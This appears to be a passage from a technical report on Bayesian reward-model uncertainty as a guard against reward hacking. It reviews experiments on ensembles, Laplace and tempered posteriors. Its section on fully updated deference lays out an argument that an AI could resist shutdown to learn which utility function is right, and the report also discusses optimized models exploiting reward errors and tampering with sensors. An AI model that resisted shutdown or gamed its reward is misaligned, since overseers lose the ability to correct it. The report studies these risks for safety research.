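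P(written reward | w) ∝ e^(c · wᵀf).

Here c measures how competent the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives

posterior(w) ∝ e^(c · wᵀf) / Z(w) × prior(w),

where Z(w) adds up the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written.

Inverse Reward Design tests a robot that must reach a target over dirt and grass, with a designer who forgets that lava exists. Because the training environment has no lava, the lava entry in the feature totals f is zero whatever reward function the designer writes. The likelihood therefore doesn't depend on the weight on lava, which keeps its prior distribution, like the weights on corner pixels that are always blank in MNIST.

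Maximizing the average reward would ignore this uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sampled reward weights from the posterior and chose the path with the highest worst-case reward across the samples. A robot that planned this way avoided lava much more often than one that followed the written reward literally. A second test modeled reward hacking with two sensors that agreed during training but not afterward, when one of them registered lava as the target. The literal robot could head for the lava, while the cautious one preferred a target that both sensors recognized.

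This method is more cautious when the prior is wider or more samples are drawn. Suppose crossing one lava cell saves three points of travel. With ten samples from a Gaussian prior with mean zero and standard deviation 1, the worst sampled weight on lava averages −1.5, so the robot typically crosses. With a standard deviation of 4, it averages −6.2 and the robot goes around. With a standard deviation of 1 but 1,000 samples, it averages −3.2, which is also low enough that the robot avoids the lava on average.

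The worst case also depends on where the designer sets zero on the reward scale. If one option scores zero under every sampled reward, the robot will choose it unless another option scores above zero under all of them. Measuring rewards relative to average behavior in the training environment worked best in these tests, probably because the test environments were so similar.

The method needs a prior that gives some weight to the intended reward or a good approximation of it, and features that can express that reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of terrain described only by its red, green and blue values. A weighted sum of those values probably can't penalize lava without also misjudging other terrain. In their harder tests, the designer forgot lava and no feature indicated it directly. The cautious robot still did well when the reward used raw sensor readings. All the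 methods did worse when a classifier first labeled each cell as dirt, grass or target, because some lava cells then looked like targets.

Their model of the designer also leaves out systematic bias, such as a consistent preference for long answers. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. The researchers suggest asking the designer about such cases, which again raises the question of when an uncertain agent should keep listening.

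### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. The essay *updated deference*, first published on the alignment website Arbital, develops this into a general objection.

Suppose an AI considers three utility functions equally likely, and each one's best outcome is worthless under the others. It starts to pursue the first, and its programmers reach for the off switch. This rules out the first function and leaves two. Guessing between them would achieve 50% of the possible value on average. If humans acting alone would achieve 70%, shutdown is better than guessing. But the AI may be able to avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which function is right, and then achieve 100%. An AI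 that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown.

If human behavior were uninformative about the right utility function, the AI would have no reason to keep learning from it. The AI would also have no reason to defer to people, since it would no longer expect them to pursue that function. If some uncertainty can never be resolved, the AI averages over the remaining possibilities and behaves as if it had one fixed utility function.

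This is harmful only if the prior or likelihood leads the AI to the wrong function even after it has seen all the evidence. The theorems on misspecification showed that a posterior can concentrate on a wrong parameter. An agent with such a posterior would treat almost any objection to its best-scoring answer as human error.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, includes an exchange between Stuart Russell, a coauthor of the off-switch game, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Russell objected that an AI could become certain of a terrible utility function only if its prior assigned zero probability to every better one. With a broad prior, he argued, the AI would start out cautious, ask permission and gradually converge on the truth. If the prior left out the true function but included one whose pursuit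 gave people 99.9% as much utility, people would probably still do far better than on their own. Russell added that continuing to observe is itself an action, so the AI has a reason to ask permission for that too unless it is guaranteed to be harmless.

Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops learning when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. He thought every learning rule that anyone can currently state would lead an AI to values far from human ones. An AI with a perfect rule would need no off switch, but if the rule were even slightly wrong, the AI would not let its programmers correct the remaining error.

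The post concludes that the disagreement depends on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human utility that can't be corrected. Russell's 99.9% condition is stricter than it may seem, because it concerns the outcome the AI reaches by maximizing its utility function. A reward model can agree with judges on 99.9% of ordinary comparisons and still give its highest score to a worthless answer. The evidence on reward hacking therefore supports Yudkowsky's concern about small errors in a learned objective. It doesn't show that such errors can't be corrected, since developers can collect judgments on the answers a search finds by exploiting them.

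### A Bayesian bound on harm

Another approach blocks individual actions that could be harmful and does not change the agent's objective. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider a countable set of theories about the world, each of which gives a probability of harm for any proposed action. They want an upper limit on the probability of harm under the true theory without knowing which theory is true.

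The main bound on harm in "Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?" (Bengio et al., 2024) does not require independent data, which matters because an agent's actions influence what it observes. The method ranks theories by posterior probability and counts a theory as plausible if it holds at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. A guard then blocks an action if any plausible theory gives it a probability of harm above a set threshold.

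The proof rests on how the posterior probability of the true theory changes over time. When that theory generates the data, the reciprocal of its posterior probability never rises on average. The chance that the posterior probability ever falls below δ times the prior probability is therefore at most δ. This gives the condition

α < δ × prior probability of the true theory.

If it holds, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always among the plausible ones, and the guard never underestimates the harm.

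No value of α meets the condition unless the true theory has a prior probability above zero. Bengio and colleagues note that if the true theory is missing from the set and the data are independent, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to it. Those theories may greatly underestimate the harm in rare cases.

Bengio and colleagues tested the bound on a game with ten actions, where the reward depended on ten unknown yes-or-no values. A reward above a certain level caused an explosion and ended the game. The prior gave each of the 1,024 combinations equal probability, so it included the true one. For a 95% guarantee, α has to be below about 0.00005. With α close to zero, the guard blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little. With large α, the guard let through many dangerous actions. With intermediate values, it performed roughly as well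 as a guard that used the average harm probability across the posterior, which has no such guarantee.

The bound does have an advantage over a posterior mean when two theories fit the data equally well. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when sensors record harm. Their predictions agree until something tampers with the sensors, so no earlier data can separate them. If α is small enough, both theories probably remain plausible until the first tampering attempt. The guard can then block that attempt if tampering counts as harm under the first theory. With a posterior mean, the result would depend on how the prior divided probability between the two theories.

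For a large network, developers would have to approximate both the posterior and the search for the most cautious plausible theory. Bengio and colleagues list how to handle the resulting errors as an open problem, including how to keep the agent that proposes actions from learning to exploit loopholes in the risk estimate.

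## Experiments that optimize against reward models with uncertainty estimates

Researchers can directly test whether an uncertainty penalty guards against reward hacking in language models. They optimize answers against a learned reward, with and without the penalty, and use a more reliable judge to check whether the answers improved.

### A larger model in place of human judges

Using people as that judge is too expensive, because one experiment can need scores for millions of answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large "gold" reward model instead. The gold model labels pairs of answers to train a smaller proxy reward model, then scores the answers produced by optimizing against the proxy.

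Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion, and the dataset had 100,000 comparisons. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed

gold score = d(a − b·d),

where a and b depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back at its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If it peaked at 21 answers, for example, the improvement would be gone by about 11,700. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt and then tested it successfully on up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, b·log d replaces b·d, so the penalty term grows more slowly.

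In their reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty did not change the gold score at a given KL divergence, so it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. An uncertainty penalty should therefore raise the best gold score that the search can reach, not just slow the optimization down.

Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall as the proxy score rose, so the proxies' errors must have been heavier-tailed or more systematic than independent Gaussian noise. With independent Gaussian errors, the expected gold score would have kept rising with the proxy score, only more slowly.

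Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used the same design with newer models, a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them off, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. They also proved an upper limit on the improvement. If gold rewards have standard deviation σ, the developer has M comparisons, and the KL divergence is at most K, then

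gain in gold reward ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If comparisons on one prompt revealed nothing about the other 999, p would be 1/1,000 and the data term would be log 601, or 6.4. Optimizing beyond a KL divergence of 6.4 could not raise the limit, which would be 3.6σ. With a tenth of the data it would be 2.9σ.

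The proof covers any way of using the comparisons, so the limit applies to every posterior and every penalty. A guard can help a developer get closer to the limit but not past it. The proof assumes that each answer's reward is independent of the others, whereas a real reward model learns about an answer from similar ones. Even so, a formula of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in Aouad and colleagues' experiments.

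Experiments with a gold model leave out some problems that human judges would cause. The gold model gives each answer one fixed score, so its preferences never form a cycle. Gao and colleagues also used labels without noise. The design therefore tests well for errors from limited data or a small proxy, but poorly for a misspecified likelihood.

### Ensembles from 2022 to 2024

Early evidence on the quality of uncertainty estimates was discouraging. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained an ensemble in which each member saw a random resample of the comparisons and started with a different final layer. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, but the disagreement among its members was only weakly correlated with its errors. Choosing new comparisons by disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random. Gleave and Irving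 suspected that the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained language model. These results come from preference data, not from answers selected by a search.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested ensembles in the gold-model design and compared three ways to combine the members' scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The table applies these rules to three invented answers, with a variance weight of 0.5.

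| | Ordinary answer | Exploit that fools one member | Exploit that fools all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' scores | 3.2, 3.0, 2.8 | 9.0, 2.0, 1.0 | 6.2, 6.0, 5.8 |
| Mean | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Minimum | 2.8 | 1.0 | 5.8 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 3.0 | −2.3 | 6.0 |

Coste and colleagues point out that taking the mean lets a single faulty ensemble member determine the result. The other two rules prevent that exploit, but none of the three prevents an exploit that every member overrates. Yang and colleagues describe all three rules as effective against overoptimization in these experiments.

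Taking the lowest score in the ensemble leaves no weight to tune, but the size of the ensemble has a similar effect. For Gaussian scores, the lowest of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten is 1.54 below it. Adding members therefore makes the rule more conservative even if the spread of their scores stays the same.

Eisenstein and colleagues, in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), tested Gleave and Irving's explanation by comparing two kinds of ensemble. The members of one differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning, while the members of the other were also pretrained separately. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that separate pretraining made the ensembles more effective. Separate pretraining did not eliminate hacking, however, because a search could still exploit errors that all the members shared.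 A larger penalty on disagreement would not have helped, because shared errors cannot be detected from the scores alone.

Separate pretraining is also far too expensive for most developers, and later work moved toward ensembles that need less computation. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, objected that even ensembles of small adapters take extra memory and computing time, and sought an uncertainty estimate that could be added to any trained reward model. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* puts several linear output layers on one shared network and takes the minimum of their scores. According to Yang and colleagues, another group found that ensembles of adapters did about as well as ensembles of full models in best-of-n sampling, while ensembles of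 final layers gave limited improvements. This fits Gleave and Irving's suspicion, since there are fewer ways for members' scores to differ when they share more of their network.

### A Laplace posterior on adapter weights

Yang and colleagues' experiment, described at the start of this report, is the most direct test of whether a Bayesian posterior can reduce reward hacking. They sampled 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, used the proxy to select among them, and scored the selected answers with the gold model. With the ordinary proxy, the gold score eventually fell as the number of answers grew. Subtracting a penalty based on the Laplace posterior from the proxy's score gave higher gold scores. An ensemble without a penalty also did much better than the single proxy, and adding Laplace penalties to the ensemble improved it further. They plot these gains as curves of normalized scores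 and give no overall figure for their size.

The gains depended on the penalty weight, k. Yang and colleagues first tried k = 1, 3, 5 and 10, then values up to 30. The larger weights reduced performance, especially when the penalty used the standard deviation instead of the variance. They also claim a benefit in reinforcement learning in their conclusion, but the experiments they describe apply the penalty only in best-of-n sampling.

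The prior was a zero-mean Gaussian on the adapter weights. Yang and colleagues do not report its precision λ or how they chose it, although λ alone sets the posterior's width in directions that the comparisons did not cover. They trained the adapter without weight decay, the term that such a prior would add to the training loss, so the prior affected the posterior's width but not its center.

Their formula for ensembles raises another problem. For J members with standard deviations s₁ to s_J, the penalty uses

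standard deviation of the average = √(s₁² + … + s_J²) / J.

The formula is correct if the members' errors are independent. If five members each give an exploit a standard deviation of 2, the formula gives 0.89, so averaging cuts the penalty by more than half. But if all five make the same mistake, averaging doesn't reduce it, and the standard deviation should still be 2. The formula also leaves out disagreement between the members' scores. The combined method did well in the experiment despite these faults, perhaps because averaging had already removed the errors that only one member made.

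### Choosing a prior on held-out preferences

*RewardUQ*'s comparison of four methods, in which no method always won, also shows how developers might choose a prior in practice.

For the Bayesian linear model, the researchers tried λ = 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. They discarded settings with poor calibration on about 1,000 held-out comparisons, then picked the one with the best balance of confident correct predictions and confident errors. This procedure selected each value for at least one language model. In an untested direction of length one, the standard deviation is 32 at λ = 0.001 and 3.2 at λ = 0.1. Small differences on familiar comparisons could therefore change a guard's penalty for a new kind of exploit tenfold.

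The formulas as printed also imply two different priors. The training loss averages over the n comparisons before adding the prior term, while the formula for the posterior's width sums over them. The same λ therefore means a prior precision of nλ for the fitted weights and λ for their uncertainty. With 62,000 comparisons and λ = 0.01, the fitted weights reflect a prior standard deviation of 0.04 and the uncertainty reflects one of 10. This may be harmless for a guard, since strong shrinkage and wide uncertainty both favor caution, but it makes λ hard to interpret.

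The ensembles in *RewardUQ* have no explicit prior. For the ensemble of 20 small networks, a training term pulls each member toward its own random starting weights, so the members still disagree somewhat where the data don't constrain them. The researchers used the same procedure to choose the strength of this pull from 0, 0.1 and 1. They left out reinforcement learning because they thought it would make the quality of the uncertainty estimates harder to isolate.

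### A sparse prior on reward factors

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) uses a prior to change the reward itself. The model describes each answer by about a thousand non-negative factors, and the reward is a weighted sum of these factors with non-negative weights. Both the factors and the weights have a Gamma(1, 1) prior, which has mean 1 and favors values near zero. A reward built from a few active factors is meant to depend less on superficial features such as length. Duan and colleagues describe no deduction for uncertainty, so the experiment tests how a Bayesian model affects the score, not how well an uncertainty penalty guards against reward hacking.

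Trained on 40,000 comparisons, the model raised accuracy on held-out preferences from 68.8% to 74.2% with one small language model and from 74.5% to 77.2% with a newer one. On a benchmark of long, well-formatted wrong answers, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.49 to 0.12. Accuracy rose much less for a strong reward model with 8 billion parameters, from 93.1% to 93.6% on a standard benchmark.

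It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from the prior. Training maximizes the average log-likelihood minus 0.00001 times the KL divergence from the prior. Each answer has its own factors, so ordinary variational inference would give their KL term a coefficient of 1. If training averages this term over the comparisons, the smaller coefficient has the same effect on the factors as raising the likelihood to a power η of 100,000, which leaves the prior almost no influence on them. All the comparisons share the weights of the sum, so the KL term for these weights would ordinarily have a coefficient of 1/40,000, and the equivalent power is only 2.5. The restriction to non-negative values may therefore matter more than the Gamma prior. Duan and colleagues also trained their small models with a learning rate five times that of the baselines, which could explain part of the difference.

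The experiment varied the KL weight, which sets how strongly the prior counts, but measured the results by accuracy. Even the worst setting reached 72.7% on RewardBench, compared with 64.5% for the ordinary reward model. Changing the weight thus made little difference on familiar tests, and the experiment did not show whether it would have changed the amount of hacking.

Two further tests involved optimization. In best-of-n sampling with up to 405 answers, the ordinary reward model's choices got lower gold scores as n grew, while the Bayesian model's choices stayed in line with the gold score. Here the gold model did not label the proxies' training data, but it was trained on preferences from the same collection, so the gold model and the proxies may have learned the same biases.

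In the second test, Duan and colleagues trained two language models by reinforcement learning and measured their accuracy on eight benchmarks. They report average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 percentage points, but the rows of their table give average gains of 7.5 and 0.2.

| Average over eight benchmarks | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OpenRLHF-Llama3-8B-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.5% | 62.1% |
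| After training with the Bayesian reward | 75.0% | 62.3% |
| After training with the best rival reward | 68.6% | 63.9% |

Two benchmarks, on reading comprehension and trivia, account for 94% of the first model's gain. For the second model, four of the five other rewards did better than the Bayesian one. Benchmark accuracy is only an indirect measure of reward hacking, because a model can become more accurate while exploiting errors in its reward.

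Two experts provided more relevant evidence by comparing 50 pairs of answers from the first model before and after training. On average they preferred the trained model's answer in 51% of pairs and the original's in 31%, but one preferred the trained model by 52% to 42% and the other by 50% to 20%. The experts did not compare it with a model trained on an ordinary reward, so their preference may reflect training in general.

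### Whether conservative training makes hacking worse

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that caution can backfire. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. A coefficient β controls how closely the model stays to its reference copy. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with three values of β, then continued training each version on math problems against the average score of three reward models. A larger β went with more measured hacking:

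| β in the first stage | Cumulative hacking measure | Average ensemble disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

"Conservative" here means a large KL coefficient. Sahoo and colleagues recorded the ensemble's disagreement but did not subtract it from the reward, so their experiment is not evidence against uncertainty penalties.

The result is also weak evidence about KL penalties. Three values fall in increasing order by chance one time in six, and the paper reports no repeated runs. The second stage used a KL penalty that also grew with β, so the runs differed in both stages. The proposed explanation is that a larger β makes the model's answers less varied, but the measured entropy was about 0.81 to 0.82 in all three versions. The paper's derivation also implies that entropy should rise with β.

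A more basic problem is that the hacking measure can report substantial hacking in a run where true performance mostly improved faster than the learned reward. It divides the learned reward and the true accuracy by their starting values, subtracts the second ratio from the first, and adds up only the positive differences. For the smallest β, the difference reached about −3 million. That could happen if the model solved none of the sampled problems at the first evaluation, since the formula would then divide later accuracy by roughly 0.0000001. The difference was negative for most of the training, which means that true accuracy had grown by a larger factor than the learned reward, but the cumulative measure leaves those periods out.

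As β increased, the answers moved slightly closer to the reward models' training data, yet ensemble disagreement about them increased. This result deserves a better test, because if it holds up, distance from the training data and ensemble disagreement could give opposite signals to a safeguard against reward hacking.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reports a more favorable result in small simulated environments. Its method reduces an agent's reward where an ensemble of value estimates disagrees or where simulated annotators give different ratings. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer hacking incidents on grid-world tasks. The method assumes that the expected error in the reward has an upper limit that rises with these two kinds of disagreement. This assumption fails when every network and annotator makes the same mistake, and the result provides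 little evidence about how often that happens with real reward models.

### Overlapping and augmented comparisons

Developers often create several comparisons from one judgment. Counting them as independent makes a reward posterior too narrow, and the size of the error depends on how the developers made the comparisons.

Storing each comparison in both orders counts its evidence twice in H, so standard deviations shrink by 29% in well-covered directions and stay the same in untested ones. *RewardUQ* avoids this double counting because it adds the reversed pairs only when it evaluates calibration.

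Rankings are more complicated. When a judge ranks m answers of equal quality at random, the number of others that a given answer beats is equally likely to be anything from 0 to m − 1, so it has variance (m² − 1)/12. If m − 1 separate judgments had decided those contests, the variance would be (m − 1)/4. The ratio is (m + 1)/3, and for answers of equal quality the correct power on the likelihood is therefore

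η = 3/(m + 1).

When four answers form six pairs, η is 0.6 and an uncorrected posterior is 23% too narrow. When nine answers form 36 pairs, η is 0.3 and the uncorrected posterior is 45% too narrow.

Many pairs can share an answer without harm if a judge makes a fresh decision about each pair, because the Bradley–Terry likelihood then counts the evidence correctly. Aouad and colleagues use such a design in their proof. Comparing every pair in a set of answers lets a developer identify the best ones. Their experiments instead use separate pairs, which show only which answer in each pair is better, and only the reward model's shared features connect one pair to the next.

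Gao and colleagues found that training a proxy four times on the same comparisons did not change the gold score, while training it once on four times as many comparisons improved the score substantially. A posterior computed as if the repetitions were new data would have become half as wide, even though the reward had not improved.

Augmentation can also add evidence in directions that no judge considered. Suppose a developer copies the compared answers, pads one answer in each pair at random, and keeps the original labels. These copies have the same counting problem as altered images, and by keeping the labels the developer also assumes that padding makes no difference. With λ = 0.25, the weight on length has a standard deviation of 2 before any data vary in length. If the model rates the answers in each pair about equal, 1,000 copied pairs whose answers differ in length by one unit reduce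 that standard deviation to 0.06, with the weight's mean near zero.

This could help guard against reward hacking, because padding would no longer earn any predicted reward. But the reward model's confidence comes from the developer's rule, so if judges in fact dislike padding, the model will still predict with near certainty that it is harmless.

### Which assumptions the experiments varied

The table shows what each experiment assumed before seeing the data and how it evaluated the result.

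| Experiment | Prior | How the researchers set its scale | What they tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | None stated; resampled ensemble | Not applicable | Preference data |
| Coste and colleagues | None stated; ensemble | Not applicable | Optimized answers |
| Yang and colleagues | Gaussian on adapter weights | Not reported | Best-of-n answers, including hacked ones |
| *RewardUQ*, linear model | Gaussian on final layer | Three values, chosen on held-out preferences | Held-out preferences |
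| Duan and colleagues | Gamma on factors and weights | Fixed; KL weight compared by accuracy | Held-out preferences and optimized answers |
| Sahoo and colleagues | None stated; resampled ensemble | Not applicable | Optimized answers to math problems |

None of these experiments varies the scale of the prior or the power on the likelihood and then measures hacking. Yang and colleagues did in effect vary the temperature, since for a Gaussian posterior this is equivalent to changing the weight k on the standard-deviation penalty. Their weights from 1 to 30 correspond to temperatures from 1 to 900 with k fixed at 1. The results suggest that raising the temperature helps up to a point and then hurts, at least for this posterior. They did not try weights below 1, which would correspond to the cold posteriors that performed well on image benchmarks.

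This comparison also can't separate a bad prior from a badly chosen penalty weight, because k scales the penalty by the same factor in familiar and unfamiliar directions. A direct test would keep one proxy and one set of sampled answers, recompute the posterior for several values of λ and η, and retune k each time. For a posterior on the final layer, this would take little extra computing, since the features and gold scores would need to be calculated only once.

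The experiments use open or purpose-built models, and none of the papers reports that a company used reward uncertainty to train a model it released.

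## Generalized and tempered posteriors compared

The optimization experiments do not show how changing the power on the likelihood or the scale of the prior would affect reward hacking. Worked examples can at least show what each change does to the guard. Statisticians have long studied such changes as repairs for misspecified models, and one version of Bayes' rule does not require any parameter setting to be true.

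### Bayes' rule without a true model

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, ask which distribution over θ best balances fitting the data against staying close to the prior. Let ℓ(θ) be the total loss of setting θ on the data, and let η be the weight on that loss. A candidate distribution q then has the cost

cost(q) = η E_q[ℓ(θ)] + KL(q ‖ prior).

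To minimize it, let Z be the average of e^(−ηℓ(θ)) under the prior, and let q*(θ) = prior(θ) e^(−ηℓ(θ)) / Z. Writing out the logarithms gives, for every q,

cost(q) = KL(q ‖ q*) − log Z.

The KL term is smallest, at zero, when q = q*, so the best choice is q* itself:

generalized posterior(θ) ∝ e^(−ηℓ(θ)) × prior(θ).

If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, the generalized posterior is the power posterior, and η = 1 gives Bayes' rule. Bissiri and colleagues use the KL divergence because they want coherent updates, which they prove require it. Updates are coherent if updating on half the data and then on the other half gives the same posterior as updating on all the data at once.

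The derivation justifies the form of the posterior but not its width. Doubling a loss function halves the posterior variance wherever the data dominate the prior, even though the same θ still minimizes the loss. Jewson points out that the argument does not guarantee that the resulting uncertainty is meaningful. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) also stresses that the weight on the loss needs to be calibrated against the prior.

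Bissiri and colleagues offer several ways to set the weight η. In one, the analyst chooses η so that the data and the prior contribute equal expected losses before any data arrive. For the squared error (θ − x)² and a Gaussian prior, this gives η = 1/(2σ²), where σ² is the noise variance. This is the same factor as in a Gaussian log-likelihood, but the analyst has to know σ² to use it.

### Why statisticians widen the posterior and neural-network researchers narrow it

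Statisticians who suspect misspecification usually choose η below 1, which widens the posterior and guards against overconfidence, while researchers who sample neural networks usually choose T below 1, which narrows it. Either choice can be right, because a wrong likelihood can make the posterior too narrow or too wide.

Kleijn and van der Vaart's example of a Gaussian model with the wrong variance shows both cases. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, point out that the right power corrects it completely. If the model assumes a variance of σ² and the true variance is σ*², that power is

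η = σ²/σ*².

η should be 1/9 if the true noise variance is nine times the assumed one, and 9 if it is a ninth of the assumed one. Image benchmarks resemble the second case, where there is less noise than the model assumes, because their labels are unusually clean and the standard treatment of augmented images weakens the likelihood further. Preference data often resemble the first case, because developers count overlapping or copied judgments as independent.

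The two groups also measure success differently. Statisticians usually check whether a 95% credible interval contains the best-fitting parameter θ* in 95% of repeated datasets. Neural-network researchers check the accuracy or log-likelihood of predictions on a test set. A posterior can do well on these measures even if its intervals are far too narrow. Neither test measures the posterior's width at the outputs a search will find.

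### What each adjustment does to padding

In the quality-and-length example, all 1,000 rated answers had quality 1 and length 1, so the ratings determined only the sum of the two weights. A power η multiplies the evidence in that direction and nothing else. The length weight then has

mean = 500η/(500η + λ),

variance = 1/(2λ) + 1/(2(500η + λ)).

A temperature T only multiplies the standard posterior's variance by T. The table shows the standard deviation and the penalized gain (with k = 1) for an answer whose only change is t extra units of length.

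| Posterior | SD, λ = 0.25 | Penalized gain, λ = 0.25 | SD, λ = 4 | Penalized gain, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.415t | −0.415t | 0.355t | +0.637t |
| T = 0.01 | 0.141t | +0.858t | 0.035t | +0.957t |
| T = 100 | 14.1t | −13.1t | 3.55t | −2.56t |
| η = 100 | 1.414t | −0.414t | 0.354t | +0.646t |
| η = 0.01 | 1.447t | −0.495t | 0.425t | +0.131t |

With λ = 0.25, the standard guard rejects padding. Cooling the posterior to T = 0.01 cuts the standard deviation tenfold, and the guard then accepts padding. Raising the likelihood to the power η = 100 sharpens the posterior just as much for ordinary answers but leaves the uncertainty about padding almost unchanged, so the guard still rejects it. A developer who wants a sharper fit on familiar data should therefore raise η rather than lower T.

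With λ = 4, the prior is too narrow, and lowering η does not fix this. Even at η = 0.01, when 1,000 ratings count as ten, the guard accepts padding. It becomes slightly more cautious, mostly because the prior pulls both weights toward zero, which lowers the mean. The guard starts to reject padding only when η falls below about 0.006. At that point the ratings count for so little that an ordinary answer's penalized reward has dropped from 1.92 to 0.35.

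At λ = 4, any temperature T above about 7.8 makes the guard reject padding, and the ordinary answer loses only about 0.1 points. But raising T to 7.8 is the same as raising k from 1 to 2.8, and the developer would have to know that the prior was too narrow. In a network with hidden layers, η can also affect unfamiliar inputs, because a new feature acts through weights that the data inform.

### SafeBayes

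The best-known rule for choosing η from the data is SafeBayes. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, tested it on a regression problem in which ordinary Bayesian inference fails badly. Each data point depends on a coin toss. On heads, x is uniform between −1 and 1, and y is pure noise around zero. On tails, the point is (0, 0). The correct prediction is zero everywhere, and the model includes it, along with polynomials of degree up to 50.

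With 100 points, ordinary Bayesian inference fits a wiggly curve through the noise. The model assumes that the noise has the same variance everywhere, but about half the points have none. The best single estimate of the variance is therefore half the true variance at the noisy points, so the model fits some of their noise as if it were signal. SafeBayes chose η ≈ 0.4, and its curve stayed close to zero. The formula for a Gaussian mean gives a similar value, 1/2, if applied to the noisy points alone.

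SafeBayes goes through the data in order. For each η on a grid, it computes the power posterior from the first i − 1 observations and scores the next one, then picks the η with the lowest total. The usual Bayesian score for the next observation is

−log E[f(next observation | θ)],

where f is the probability or density that θ gives it. SafeBayes uses

E[−log f(next observation | θ)].

The difference matters when plausible settings disagree. Suppose half the posterior gives the next judgment a probability of 90% and the other half gives it 10%. The usual score is 0.69, because the average probability is 50%, but the SafeBayes score is 1.20. In the regression problem, a mixture of wiggly curves can have a good usual score even if most individual curves are poor. Grünwald and van Ommen found that choosing η by the usual score left it close to 1 and did not help. Choosing it by the SafeBayes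 score gives a lower η, which moves the posterior back toward the simple curves that have more weight under the prior.

In further tests with up to 50 or 100 unrelated predictors, SafeBayes needed about twice as many observations as it did with a correct model, as expected when half the points carry almost no information. Ordinary Bayesian inference also recovered eventually, but much later, and it took longer with 100 predictors than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen describe their test as "evilly chosen" and say that whether real data behave this way needs further study. Preference data might behave this way, since judges may agree almost perfectly on arithmetic and barely at all on poetry.

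SafeBayes requires a lot of computation. With the grid of 25 η values used in these experiments, a dataset of 62,000 comparisons would need about 1.5 million posteriors. It also scores only observations like those already collected. In the quality-and-length example, every score depends only on the sum of the two weights, so the scores provide no information about their difference, which determines whether the guard accepts padding.

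### Coverage calibration

Syring and Martin's rule directly targets the width of the posterior. It resamples the original dataset with replacement, computes a 95% credible region from each new dataset, and counts how many regions contain the original estimate. If fewer than 95% do, it lowers η and repeats the process.

Wu and Martin compared coverage calibration with SafeBayes and two other rules. One of these matches the expected information gain of an ordinary Bayesian update, and the other matches the spread of a bootstrap. When the model was only slightly wrong, all four rules gave intervals whose coverage was close to the stated level. In a linear regression whose noise depended strongly on one of the predictors, only coverage calibration reached 95% coverage. Heavy-tailed noise changed the ranking much less.

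Wu and Martin's logistic regression is the most relevant test for reward models, because the Bradley–Terry model is a logistic regression on the differences between answers. They estimated how much a patient's blood pressure or other measurement must improve before the patient reports feeling better, using reports generated from a curve that was not logistic. When the curve was close to logistic, all four rules did reasonably well at first but got worse as the sample grew. They all did poorly when the curve was further from logistic, because they adjusted the width of a posterior that was centered in the wrong place.

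Results improved when Wu and Martin replaced the likelihood with a loss that counts how often a given threshold misclassifies a patient, so that the posterior concentrates on the threshold they wanted to estimate. Intervals from coverage calibration then reached 95% coverage at every sample size. SafeBayes still chose too large an η, and its intervals were sometimes much too narrow.

### Choosing η by held-out predictions

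Performance on held-out data, which developers often use to tune settings, gives very little information about η once data are plentiful. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, proved that if the posterior concentrates as data accumulate, every η in a fixed range eventually gives almost the same predictions, whether or not the model is correct.

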